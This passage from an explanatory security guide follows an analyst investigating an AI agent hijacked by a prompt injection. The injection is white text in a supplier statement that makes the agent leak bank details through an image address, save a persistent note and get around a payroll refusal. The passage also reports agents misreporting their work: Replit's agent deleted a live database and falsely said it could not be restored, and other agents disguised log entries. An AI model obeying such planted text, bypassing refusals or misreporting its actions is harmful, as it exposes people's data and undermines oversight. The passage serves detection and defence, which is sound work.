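The study shows that these failures can happen, but not how often, because the researchers were looking for weaknesses and did not try to estimate rates. On the project's website, Shapira and colleagues say that their set-up did not follow OpenClaw's security advice, which warns against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent. Following that advice would have prevented some of the attacks, but it might not have prevented the false report about the deleted email, since an owner could have made the same request. The website links to the raw logs, so readers can check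 the researchers' account of that case.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with an agent made by the software company Replit. According to Gizmodo, he began posting about the project on 11 July, and by the fourth day the agent was overwriting parts of the app on its own to fix bugs. Tom's Hardware reports that he complained about made-up data and about half-truths in an apology the agent wrote for him. On the ninth day, he found that the agent had deleted a live database during a freeze, when it was not supposed to change anything.

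Lemkin then asked about restoring the data. In a post from 18 July that LatestLY reproduces, he wrote that the agent had said a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He added, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." His own later post is better evidence than California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, which says that he could not reverse the changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion on 20 July and called it "unacceptable". He said the company had backups and announced that Replit would separate test databases from live ones.

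The agent admitted the deletion when Lemkin asked, but it wrongly said that the deletion could not be rolled back, which made the damage look worse than it was. Reports of failure, like reports of success, can therefore be wrong. If Lemkin had believed this one, he might have rebuilt the data by hand. Dilys should check any claim that "this cannot be undone", preferably on a copy of the database.

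It is less clear whether the agent was hiding anything. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery option. SFist (2025) quotes screenshots in which the agent wrote that it had "panicked" and made a "catastrophic failure of judgment". This is weak evidence of a cause, because a language model can write a plausible explanation whenever it is asked for one, and the screenshots do not show whether this explanation was right.

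### Error or concealment

A single false report looks the same whether the agent made a mistake or hid something. Even a consistent bias towards good news does not prove concealment, because training could produce it. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the people or programs that rate a model's answers during training may give higher ratings when it claims to have finished than when it admits a gap. The model would then learn to claim completion even with nothing specific to hide. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the GTG-1002 campaign, in which the model overstated its findings even to the attackers it was working for.

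To learn more, Dilys can tell the agent that account-015 has no deduction and ask it to check again. If it queries the ledger and corrects its report, it probably made a mistake. If it repeats the claim without a query, the problem is more serious, though this still doesn't prove concealment. The same false claim every Friday could also have a harmless cause, such as a ledger error message that the model always misreads. False claims that changed from week to week but always covered up the same activity would be more worrying.

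Altered records are much stronger evidence, because an agent that overlooks an error has no reason to delete the log entry that contains it. During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents disguised commands in their records, which is hard to explain as careless reporting. Dilys can detect such changes by comparing the agent's record with the protected logs. If entries are missing, she should first rule out ordinary causes, such as a logging software fault or routine deletion of old files.

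Invented evidence is harder to judge. Suppose the agent supports its claim about account-015 with a confirmation number that the ledger never issued. Models sometimes make up such details even when there is nothing to hide, so one false number is weak evidence of deception. The evidence is stronger if the agent produces the number only after Dilys asks for proof, or if its own record contains the true result. In *AgentSWE*, for example, the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported that two tasks had scored zero in every round, although its own record showed scores of 36 and 22 for one of them. The report also left out four results that had worsened.

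An outsider may also be responsible for the concealment. An attacker can use a prompt injection to instruct the agent to copy files and then report a normal run. Dilys should therefore search the documents the agent opened for text about what to put in the report.

She has found no altered records or invented evidence related to the three false ledger claims, and the agent has not yet had a chance to repeat or correct them, so a mistake is the best explanation so far. The omission of the payroll from the report is more suspicious, because the agent reached the payroll by working around a refusal. She can compare this report with earlier ones that followed a refusal. If those mentioned the refusal and this one did not, something about Friday's run was different.

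## Weighing the signs together and responding

By Monday 7 September, Dilys has found four of the five signs in Ruth's agent: an abnormal volume of files, an image request to a nine-day-old domain, three payroll files outside Ruth's access rights, and a false report. The fifth, the sessions in London and Virginia, had a harmless explanation. Dilys needs to decide how much the four signs prove together, because any one of them alone would usually be a false alarm.

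### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a company much larger than the wholesaler runs 20,000 agent sessions a day, and two of them are harmful. A check catches 95% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones:

```
true alerts  = 2 × 0.95      = 1.9
false alerts = 19,998 × 0.01 = 200.0
share of alerts that are true = 1.9 ÷ 201.9 = 0.9%
```

The check is accurate by most standards, yet an analyst would have to open about 106 alerts to find one real attack. Now suppose the company adds a second, independent check, which catches 80% of harmful sessions and also wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If the software raises an alert only when both checks agree, the result is very different:

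```
true alerts  = 1.9 × 0.80   = 1.52
false alerts = 200.0 × 0.01 = 2.0
share of alerts that are true = 1.52 ÷ 3.52 = 43%
```

Three or four alerts a day are few enough to investigate. But requiring both checks to flag a session misses 24% of harmful sessions, compared with 5% for the first check alone. The company can catch some of these missed sessions by storing alerts raised by only one check and reviewing them when other evidence turns up.

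A quicker way to combine more checks is to multiply odds. An alert multiplies the odds of harm by the check's catch rate divided by its false-alarm rate, which is 95 for the first check and 80 for the second. The odds start at 1 to 9,999, so alerts from both checks raise them to 95 × 80 ÷ 9,999, or about 0.76, which is the same 43% probability. Cutting the first check's false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would make its alerts ten times as strong, while raising its catch rate from 95% to 100% would make them only about 5% stronger.

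A check that misses most attacks can therefore still be useful if it rarely goes off by mistake. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends tripwires, such as fake credentials in places where no legitimate user would go. The advice concerns attackers' agents, but the same arithmetic applies to employees' agents. If a decoy file caught only 20% of harmful sessions and one harmless session in 100,000 opened it, two-thirds of its alerts would be correct. Dilys would have to keep the decoy out of the search index and away from folders that agents read in full, or harmless jobs would routinely open it.

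The figure of two harmful sessions a day is an assumption, and companies rarely know their real number. If there were twenty, about 9% of the first check's alerts would be true. The false-alarm rate is easier to measure, but only for a company that knows what its agents normally do. *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey by the security vendor Abnormal AI. About half of the respondents said they kept baselines for AI agents, compared with 76% for people's sign-ins. Nearly half said their organisations were "not at all effective" at establishing and maintaining agent baselines, though about two in five called theirs very or extremely effective. Abnormal AI has an interest in finding a gap in behavioural monitoring, and respondents were judging their own employers. Even so, many companies probably could not say whether their checks wrongly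 flag 1% of harmless sessions or 10%.

### Signs with a common cause

The 43% holds only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes, and often they don't. For example, a manager might ask an agent to move ten years of contracts to a new storage service. The job is harmless, but it would set off four checks because the agent opens thousands of files, works from a data centre abroad, sends data to a domain that nobody has contacted before, and uses temporary rights that the permission list does not yet show.

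Suppose the second check wrongly flags 30% of the harmless sessions that the first has flagged, because large jobs trigger both. The 200 false alerts then fall only to 60, and true alerts make up 1.52 of the remaining 61.5, or about 2.5%. The second check multiplies the odds that an alert is true by 2.7 instead of 80.

Dilys can measure this overlap from old alerts. She takes the sessions that the first check flagged and someone later cleared, and counts how many the second check also flagged. If she has too few, she can at least ask whether two signs have the same ordinary explanation. Running an agent on a cloud server explains both high speed and a distant address, so the two together are little more evidence of danger than either alone. High volume and false reports may also occur together in harmless work, because an agent with more files to review has more chances to skip one.

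Dilys should not count Friday's abnormal volume and the older files as two signs, because the older files caused the volume. The payroll search is separate evidence. The agent ran it after three refusals, and a larger set of delivery notes would not explain it. Thursday's image request is separate too, because it came from a different job on a different day.

### Putting events in order

A theft through a hijacked agent usually follows a recognisable order. The agent reads something an outsider wrote, opens data it does not normally use, sends something to a new destination, and reports that all went well. Later events depend on earlier ones, since the agent cannot follow an instruction it has not read or send data it does not have. Jon Baker of AttackIQ told IT Brew something similar about intruders, that if an attacker must achieve A before B and C, a defender who blocks A prevents all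 three.

To see the order, Dilys puts the events from all her logs on one timeline, after correcting for any difference between the clocks:

| Time | Event | What it may indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 09:14:07 | The agent opens statement-017 | Outside content |
| Thursday 09:15:06 | Ruth's browser requests an image from a nine-day-old domain | New destination |
| Friday 10:40 | The agent lists the folder above the payroll | Possibly nothing |
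| Friday 10:41:28 | The document store refuses a payroll file for the third time | Unusual access |
| Friday 10:41:33 | The agent gets the payroll text through the search service | Unusual access |
| Friday, after 12:50 | The agent's report leaves out the payroll and the older files | False report |

The two days have different session numbers, so software that examined one session at a time would not show both days' events together. Dilys has to group the events by agent and requester as well.

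When four events occur in the order typical of a theft, that order at most doubles the odds of harm. Harmless jobs also start with reading and end with a report, so only the two middle events can realistically swap places. The order could multiply the odds by as much as 24, the number of possible orders, only if harmless events came in random order.

The order of events is better for ruling out causes. If the agent had searched for the payroll before it opened any delivery notes on Friday, nothing in Friday's files could have prompted the search, and Dilys would have to look at earlier runs. A match in content is much stronger evidence than a match in time. The domain in the image request also appears in statement-017, which is far better evidence that the two events are linked than the 59 seconds between them.

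### TraceAegis, a detector that learns sequences

Writing a rule for every suspicious sequence would take a long time. In *TraceAegis*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) instead built a detector that learns normal sequences from past runs. It needs only the order, inputs and outputs of the tool calls, which a gateway between the agent and its tools can record.

One of the agents used to test TraceAegis directs patients to the right department of a clinic. It fetches a list of symptom keywords, uses another tool to find which departments suit the patient, and then fetches a checklist from each one. TraceAegis sorts these tools into levels by the order in which they run. Tools that can run in either order, such as those that fetch the orthopaedics and psychiatry checklists, share a level. TraceAegis then splits each run into short units that follow the levels, and a language model summarises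 the conditions for each unit, such as knee or arm pain leading to orthopaedics.

TraceAegis first checks whether a new run contains any unit it has not seen before, such as fetching a checklist before looking up the symptoms. If the order is familiar, it compares the run's details with the learned conditions. A run that sends someone with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department has a normal order but fails this second check.

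Liu and colleagues tested the detector on the clinic agent and on an agent that submits purchase requests for a car manufacturer. For each agent they generated 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal runs had new and malicious sequences, and the other half had familiar sequences with the wrong content. The table gives the results with the language model DeepSeek-V3:

| Abnormal runs caught | Clinic agent | Purchasing agent |
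|---|---|---|
| New sequences, out of 150 | 141 | 150 |
| Familiar sequences with wrong content, out of 150 | 148 | 130 |
| Total, out of 300 | 289 | 280 |
| Total for DeepSeek-V3 without TraceAegis, out of 300 | 233 | 227 |

Without the splitting into short units, the share of correct alarms for the clinic agent fell from 97% to 65%. The choice of model also matters. With Gemma-3-27B-IT, a smaller model, TraceAegis caught only 64 of the 150 purchase requests with wrong content.

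A 97% share of correct alarms does not solve the problem of false alerts because the test, judging by the published scores, contained about as many harmless runs as abnormal ones. TraceAegis wrongly flagged about 10 of 300 harmless clinic runs (3.3%) and about 21 of 300 harmless purchasing runs (7%). At the clinic rates, the company with 20,000 sessions a day would get about 667 false alerts a day and fewer than two true ones, so only 0.3% of its alerts would be true.

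The researchers also tried TraceAegis at a technology company, on an agent that looks for security flaws in software. The company's testers attacked the agent, in one case by hiding instructions in a configuration file in a public code repository. When the agent fetched the file, it started writing its report before, rather than after, checking its findings. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 abnormal sequences from these tests. Liu and colleagues do not report how many false alarms it raised at the company, a figure Dilys would need before using the detector there.

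All three agents followed fairly fixed workflows. An agent that chooses its own steps would constantly produce new sequences, and the detector would probably flag many of them. Ruth's regular jobs suit the method better. On Friday, a payroll search straight after a refusal would have been a new sequence. But on Thursday, the agent put the image in its report without any extra tool calls, so the order check would have found nothing.

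### Microsoft's six detections for agents

Dilys can get some of these signals from a product she may already have. Microsoft documents six risk detections for agents that use an agent identity in Entra. Most of them correspond only roughly to the five signs:

| Entra detection | What triggers it | Nearest sign |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in spike | The agent signs in more often than usual | Speed or volume |
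| Unfamiliar resource access | The agent targets resources it does not usually access | Access beyond the requester's rights |
| Failed access attempt | The agent tries and fails to reach resources it has no right to | Access beyond the requester's rights |
| Sign-in by risky user | The agent signs in for a person whom Entra has rated as risky | Possibly two distant places, through the person's own rating |
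| Confirmed compromised | An administrator has marked the agent as compromised | None, since somebody has already reached a verdict |
| Microsoft Entra threat intelligence | The activity fits a known pattern of attack | Any of the five, depending on the pattern |

An agent can sign in once and then open 2,400 files, so the sign-in spike detection would not replace a count of files opened. The unfamiliar resource detection compares the agent with its own past activity, not with what the requester is entitled to access. None of the detections specifically covers outbound links or compares the agent's report with the system of record.

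In May 2026, Microsoft's documentation listed all six as "offline", meaning that Microsoft calculates them after the event. Microsoft may have added faster ones since, so Dilys should check the current list before relying on Entra to stop anything. Microsoft keeps the detections for up to 90 days. The Australian agency in the Medicare case learned of its breach after 84 days, so a company that wants a safety margin should export the detections to its own storage.

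Once an agent is on Entra's list, an administrator can disable it, which blocks its sign-ins to Entra and every connected application. Confirming a compromise raises the agent's risk to high, but this blocks access only if the company has a policy to do so. An administrator can close a harmless alert with "confirm safe", which tells Entra to avoid flagging similar activity, or "dismiss risk", which leaves similar alerts on. For a harmless burst of activity at the end of the month, Dilys should dismiss the risk, since a thief's activity might look much the same. None of these actions would affect the old ledger, which takes Ruth's own login.

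### What to do after a credible alert

The response should start before anyone knows the cause, and some steps can destroy evidence that later ones need. This order avoids most of the problems:

1. Stop the agent's session.
2. Revoke the right token.
3. Preserve the records.
4. Check the system of record.
5. Find the cause.
6. Tell the requester.
7. Repair the damage.

The first step needs a switch that somebody has tested in advance. In August 2026, the NCSC issued interim advice on agents while it prepared formal guidance. According to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, the advice says that a company should always be able to "pull the plug" as soon as it detects or hears of an incident. In the same article, Harshil Parikh of the software-security company Checkmarx adds that somebody must be able to do so "without a meeting". Dilys suspends the agent's server instead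 of deleting it, because it may hold the model's input and other evidence. She also cancels next Friday's scheduled run and looks for any background programs or other agents that the agent started.

Stopping the session does not stop an intruder who has copied a token. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* lists what an agent might hold besides its obvious login: API keys, access grants, keys for remote servers, and sessions that are already signed in. For the document store and the mail system, Dilys can revoke the agent's own tokens without interrupting Ruth. She also has to revoke the underlying grant, or the agent's software may request new tokens. Some services check only a token's signature and expiry time, so they accept a revoked token until it expires. The agent uses Ruth's password for the ledger, so Dilys has to change it and sign Ruth out,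 which interrupts Ruth's work as well.

The records to preserve include the agent's own record, the services' logs, the permission lists and the exact files the agent read. Dilys should also ask the agent's provider to keep its logs. Short-lived agents need particular care. Pogorelec quotes a software company's security chief on the difficulty of auditing AI activity that lasted just 30 seconds on a virtual machine. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* and concluded that even detailed logs do not necessarily contain enough evidence. For example, a complete list of the tool calls made by Ruth's agent would not contain the text it wrote into its final report.

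Next, Dilys checks the system of record before anyone acts on the agent's report. Martin was about to pay suppliers from Friday's list, so she asks him to hold those payments while she compares the list with the ledger. Finding the cause can take days, and the payments may be due sooner.

Telling Ruth, the requester, is the sixth step because Dilys should first know what happened, but Dilys may have to ask her questions much earlier. Dilys calls Ruth instead of emailing, in case an intruder can read the mailbox. She should also make clear that she isn't accusing Ruth of the actions logged under Ruth's name.

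Restoring the data isn't enough, because if Dilys restarted the agent with the same files, permissions and stored instructions, the same thing could happen again. The Australian Signals Directorate's joint guidance with its partner agencies recommends keeping earlier versions of an agent so that a company can return to one that behaved well. That works only if the company knows when the trouble started, which is another reason to find the cause first.

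### Which alerts should stop an agent automatically

A person takes minutes or hours to react, so some responses have to be automatic. Whether stopping is worthwhile depends on the probability *p* that the alert is true:

```
stop if  p × loss prevented  >  (1 − p) × cost of a wrong stop
```

Suppose a harmful session costs £20,000, a wrong stop costs £200, and a stop always comes in time. Stopping a session then breaks even when the probability that it is harmful is 200 ÷ 20,200, or about 1%. At the company with 20,000 sessions, the probability that a session flagged by the first check is harmful is just below that. Stopping every session this check flags would cost £40,000 a day for 200 wrong stops and prevent £38,000 of losses. Stopping only the sessions flagged by both of two independent checks would cost £400 a day for wrong stops and prevent £30,400 of losses.

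The harm from a wrong stop varies widely with what the agent is doing and when. If Ruth's agent stops while it is reading statements, she can restart it and lose only eleven minutes. If it stops halfway through a set of deductions, some accounts are correct and others are not, and a careless restart could deduct the same amount twice. A wrong stop on the last day for payroll could leave staff unpaid. Over time, frequent wrong stops may also lead employees to use undeclared agents that nobody can stop.

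ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* describes an NCSC framework for estimating the risk of defensive actions, so that companies can automate the safest ones first. The safest actions often advise a person instead of changing a system. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, says more research is needed on how to prove that an apparently low-risk action is in fact low-risk.

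Often the software can hold or block a single action without stopping the whole job. Dilys might choose these responses:

| Alert | Automatic response | Cost if the alert is false |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's token arrives from a network unrelated to its provider | Revoke that token | The job fails and needs a new token |
| The agent gets a refusal and then tries another route to the same content | Pause the session | A delay until somebody reviews it |
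| The agent tries to delete or change a log | Hold the request and pause the session | A delay to routine maintenance |
| The agent's report contains an external image | Display the report without the image | A missing logo |
| Volume is high, and nothing else is unusual | Tell an analyst | A few minutes of the analyst's time |
| A report contradicts the ledger | Hold any payment that depends on it | A late payment |

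The first row depends on Dilys keeping the provider's list of addresses up to date. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance supports the third row, since it tells companies to quarantine requests to delete logs until a person approves them. It also says that the company, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

High volume alone does not justify stopping an agent, because interrupting a large legitimate job is disruptive. Stopping an agent after a false report achieves little, because the agent has usually finished by then.

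### Detection against permissions

There is a good argument that all of this comes too late. On Thursday, Ruth's browser requested the image only 59 seconds after the agent opened statement-017, which was too soon for any analyst to step in. An offline detection would have come after the request. In August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned actions on the open internet, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the NCSC, said that relying on detection alone after the event "will not be enough". On this view, a company should give agents so few permissions that a hijacked one can do little harm.

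The joint guidance that CISA and its partners released on 1 May takes much the same position. In one of its scenarios, an agent manages purchasing and has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises one of the agent's minor tools and inherits those privileges. The attacker can then change contracts and approve payments without raising an alert, because the log entries look normal. Better monitoring might eventually detect this, but with narrower access the attacker could have done far less.

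However, an agent needs some permissions to be useful, and permitted actions can also do harm. Cunningham (2026) points out in *AI Agents* that an agent can work exactly as its owner intended and still create a risk, for example by using sensitive information in an unexpected context. Cunningham works for Darktrace, which sells behavioural monitoring, but Ruth's case supports her point. On Thursday, the agent read suppliers' bank details with Ruth's permission, as it does every month. It was also allowed to write a report, but it did harm by putting the bank details into the report as part of an image address.

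Darktrace describes a similar problem in a real intrusion, though the intruder was an outside attacker, not an employee's agent. The attacker used a compromised user account in a customer's Microsoft cloud to list keys and secrets across many services, then used application identities to collect more credentials, change firewall rules and run scripts. An administrator might do any of these on a normal day, and according to Darktrace only the combination pointed to an intrusion.

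Permissions should prevent harm that is fast or irreversible. A rule against external images takes effect before the browser sends anything, whereas even a perfect alert comes afterwards. Detection has to cover the actions that the job requires. No permission would have prevented the agent from reporting a £410 deduction when the ledger showed £140. Detection can also reveal that a permission does not work as intended. Dilys discovered that the search service ignored payroll restrictions only because she compared the agent's files with Ruth's access rights.

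The guidance goes further and recommends that companies use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A strict reading would rule out letting Ruth's agent change what the wholesaler owes its suppliers. A company that ignores this advice can still require a person to approve each change.

### The instruction in statement-017

Dilys now looks for the cause. Her earlier search of statement-017 found the image address in a small logo on the first page. This time she runs her saved copy through the program that extracts text for the agent, and it returns a paragraph she has never seen, written in tiny white letters on the last page.

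It tells any AI assistant that reads the file to end its report with the logo and to add suppliers' bank details to the logo's address, with each letter and digit replaced by the next one. Dilys reverses this in the 160 characters from Thursday's report and gets the names and bank details of four suppliers. She had found nothing readable before because the text was not in Base64.

The paragraph also explains what the agent did on Friday. It tells the assistant to save a note for its next job, with instructions to collect old invoices and payroll files, send them out in the same way and mention neither in its report. The agent's software keeps such notes and adds them to the model's input at the start of every run. Saving a note doesn't require a request to another system, so the save did not appear among the tool calls. On Friday, the agent read its note, copied the older invoices in alphabetical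 order and got around the document store's refusal to provide the payroll files.

The agent did not follow the last part of the note. Friday's report contains no image, the proxy logged no further request to the domain, and the agent has no browsing tool. The list it emailed to Martin contains no payroll text either. The payroll data therefore probably never reached the attacker. Dilys cannot tell why the agent did not follow that part, but a model may follow one planted instruction and miss another.

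Two other puzzles turn out to be unrelated to the attack. The provider's server log shows that the two unexplained ledger entries from Virginia were automatic retries. The ledger's replies did not arrive within thirty seconds, so the agent's software repeated both calls but recorded each only once. Dilys then sets up a copy of the agent with read-only access to the ledger and no stored notes, and tells it that account-015 has no deduction. The copy queries the ledger and corrects its report, so the three false claims were most likely ordinary mistakes.

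Dilys calls the supplier on a number from the purchasing team's records. The supplier's own copy of the statement has no hidden paragraph. The document store's log shows that somebody uploaded the altered version at 02:40 on 2 September with the supplier's password, from a hosting company that the supplier does not use. Dilys cannot identify who uploaded it.

She tells Ruth what happened, and Ruth makes the two missing deductions and gives Martin the right figure for account-022. The company warns the four suppliers, since a criminal who knows their bank details could send convincing fake invoices, and asks its lawyers whether it has to report the payroll access. Dilys deletes the agent's notes, resets the supplier's password and gives the agent new tokens. She has the search service check each searcher's permissions, hides bank details from the agent's view of the ledger and blocks external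 images in its reports. From now on, Ruth will approve each deduction before the agent makes it.

Before the next weekly run, Dilys puts a hidden but harmless instruction to add an image from a server the wholesaler owns into a test statement. The agent still follows the instruction and adds the image to its report, but Ruth's browser no longer requests the image.
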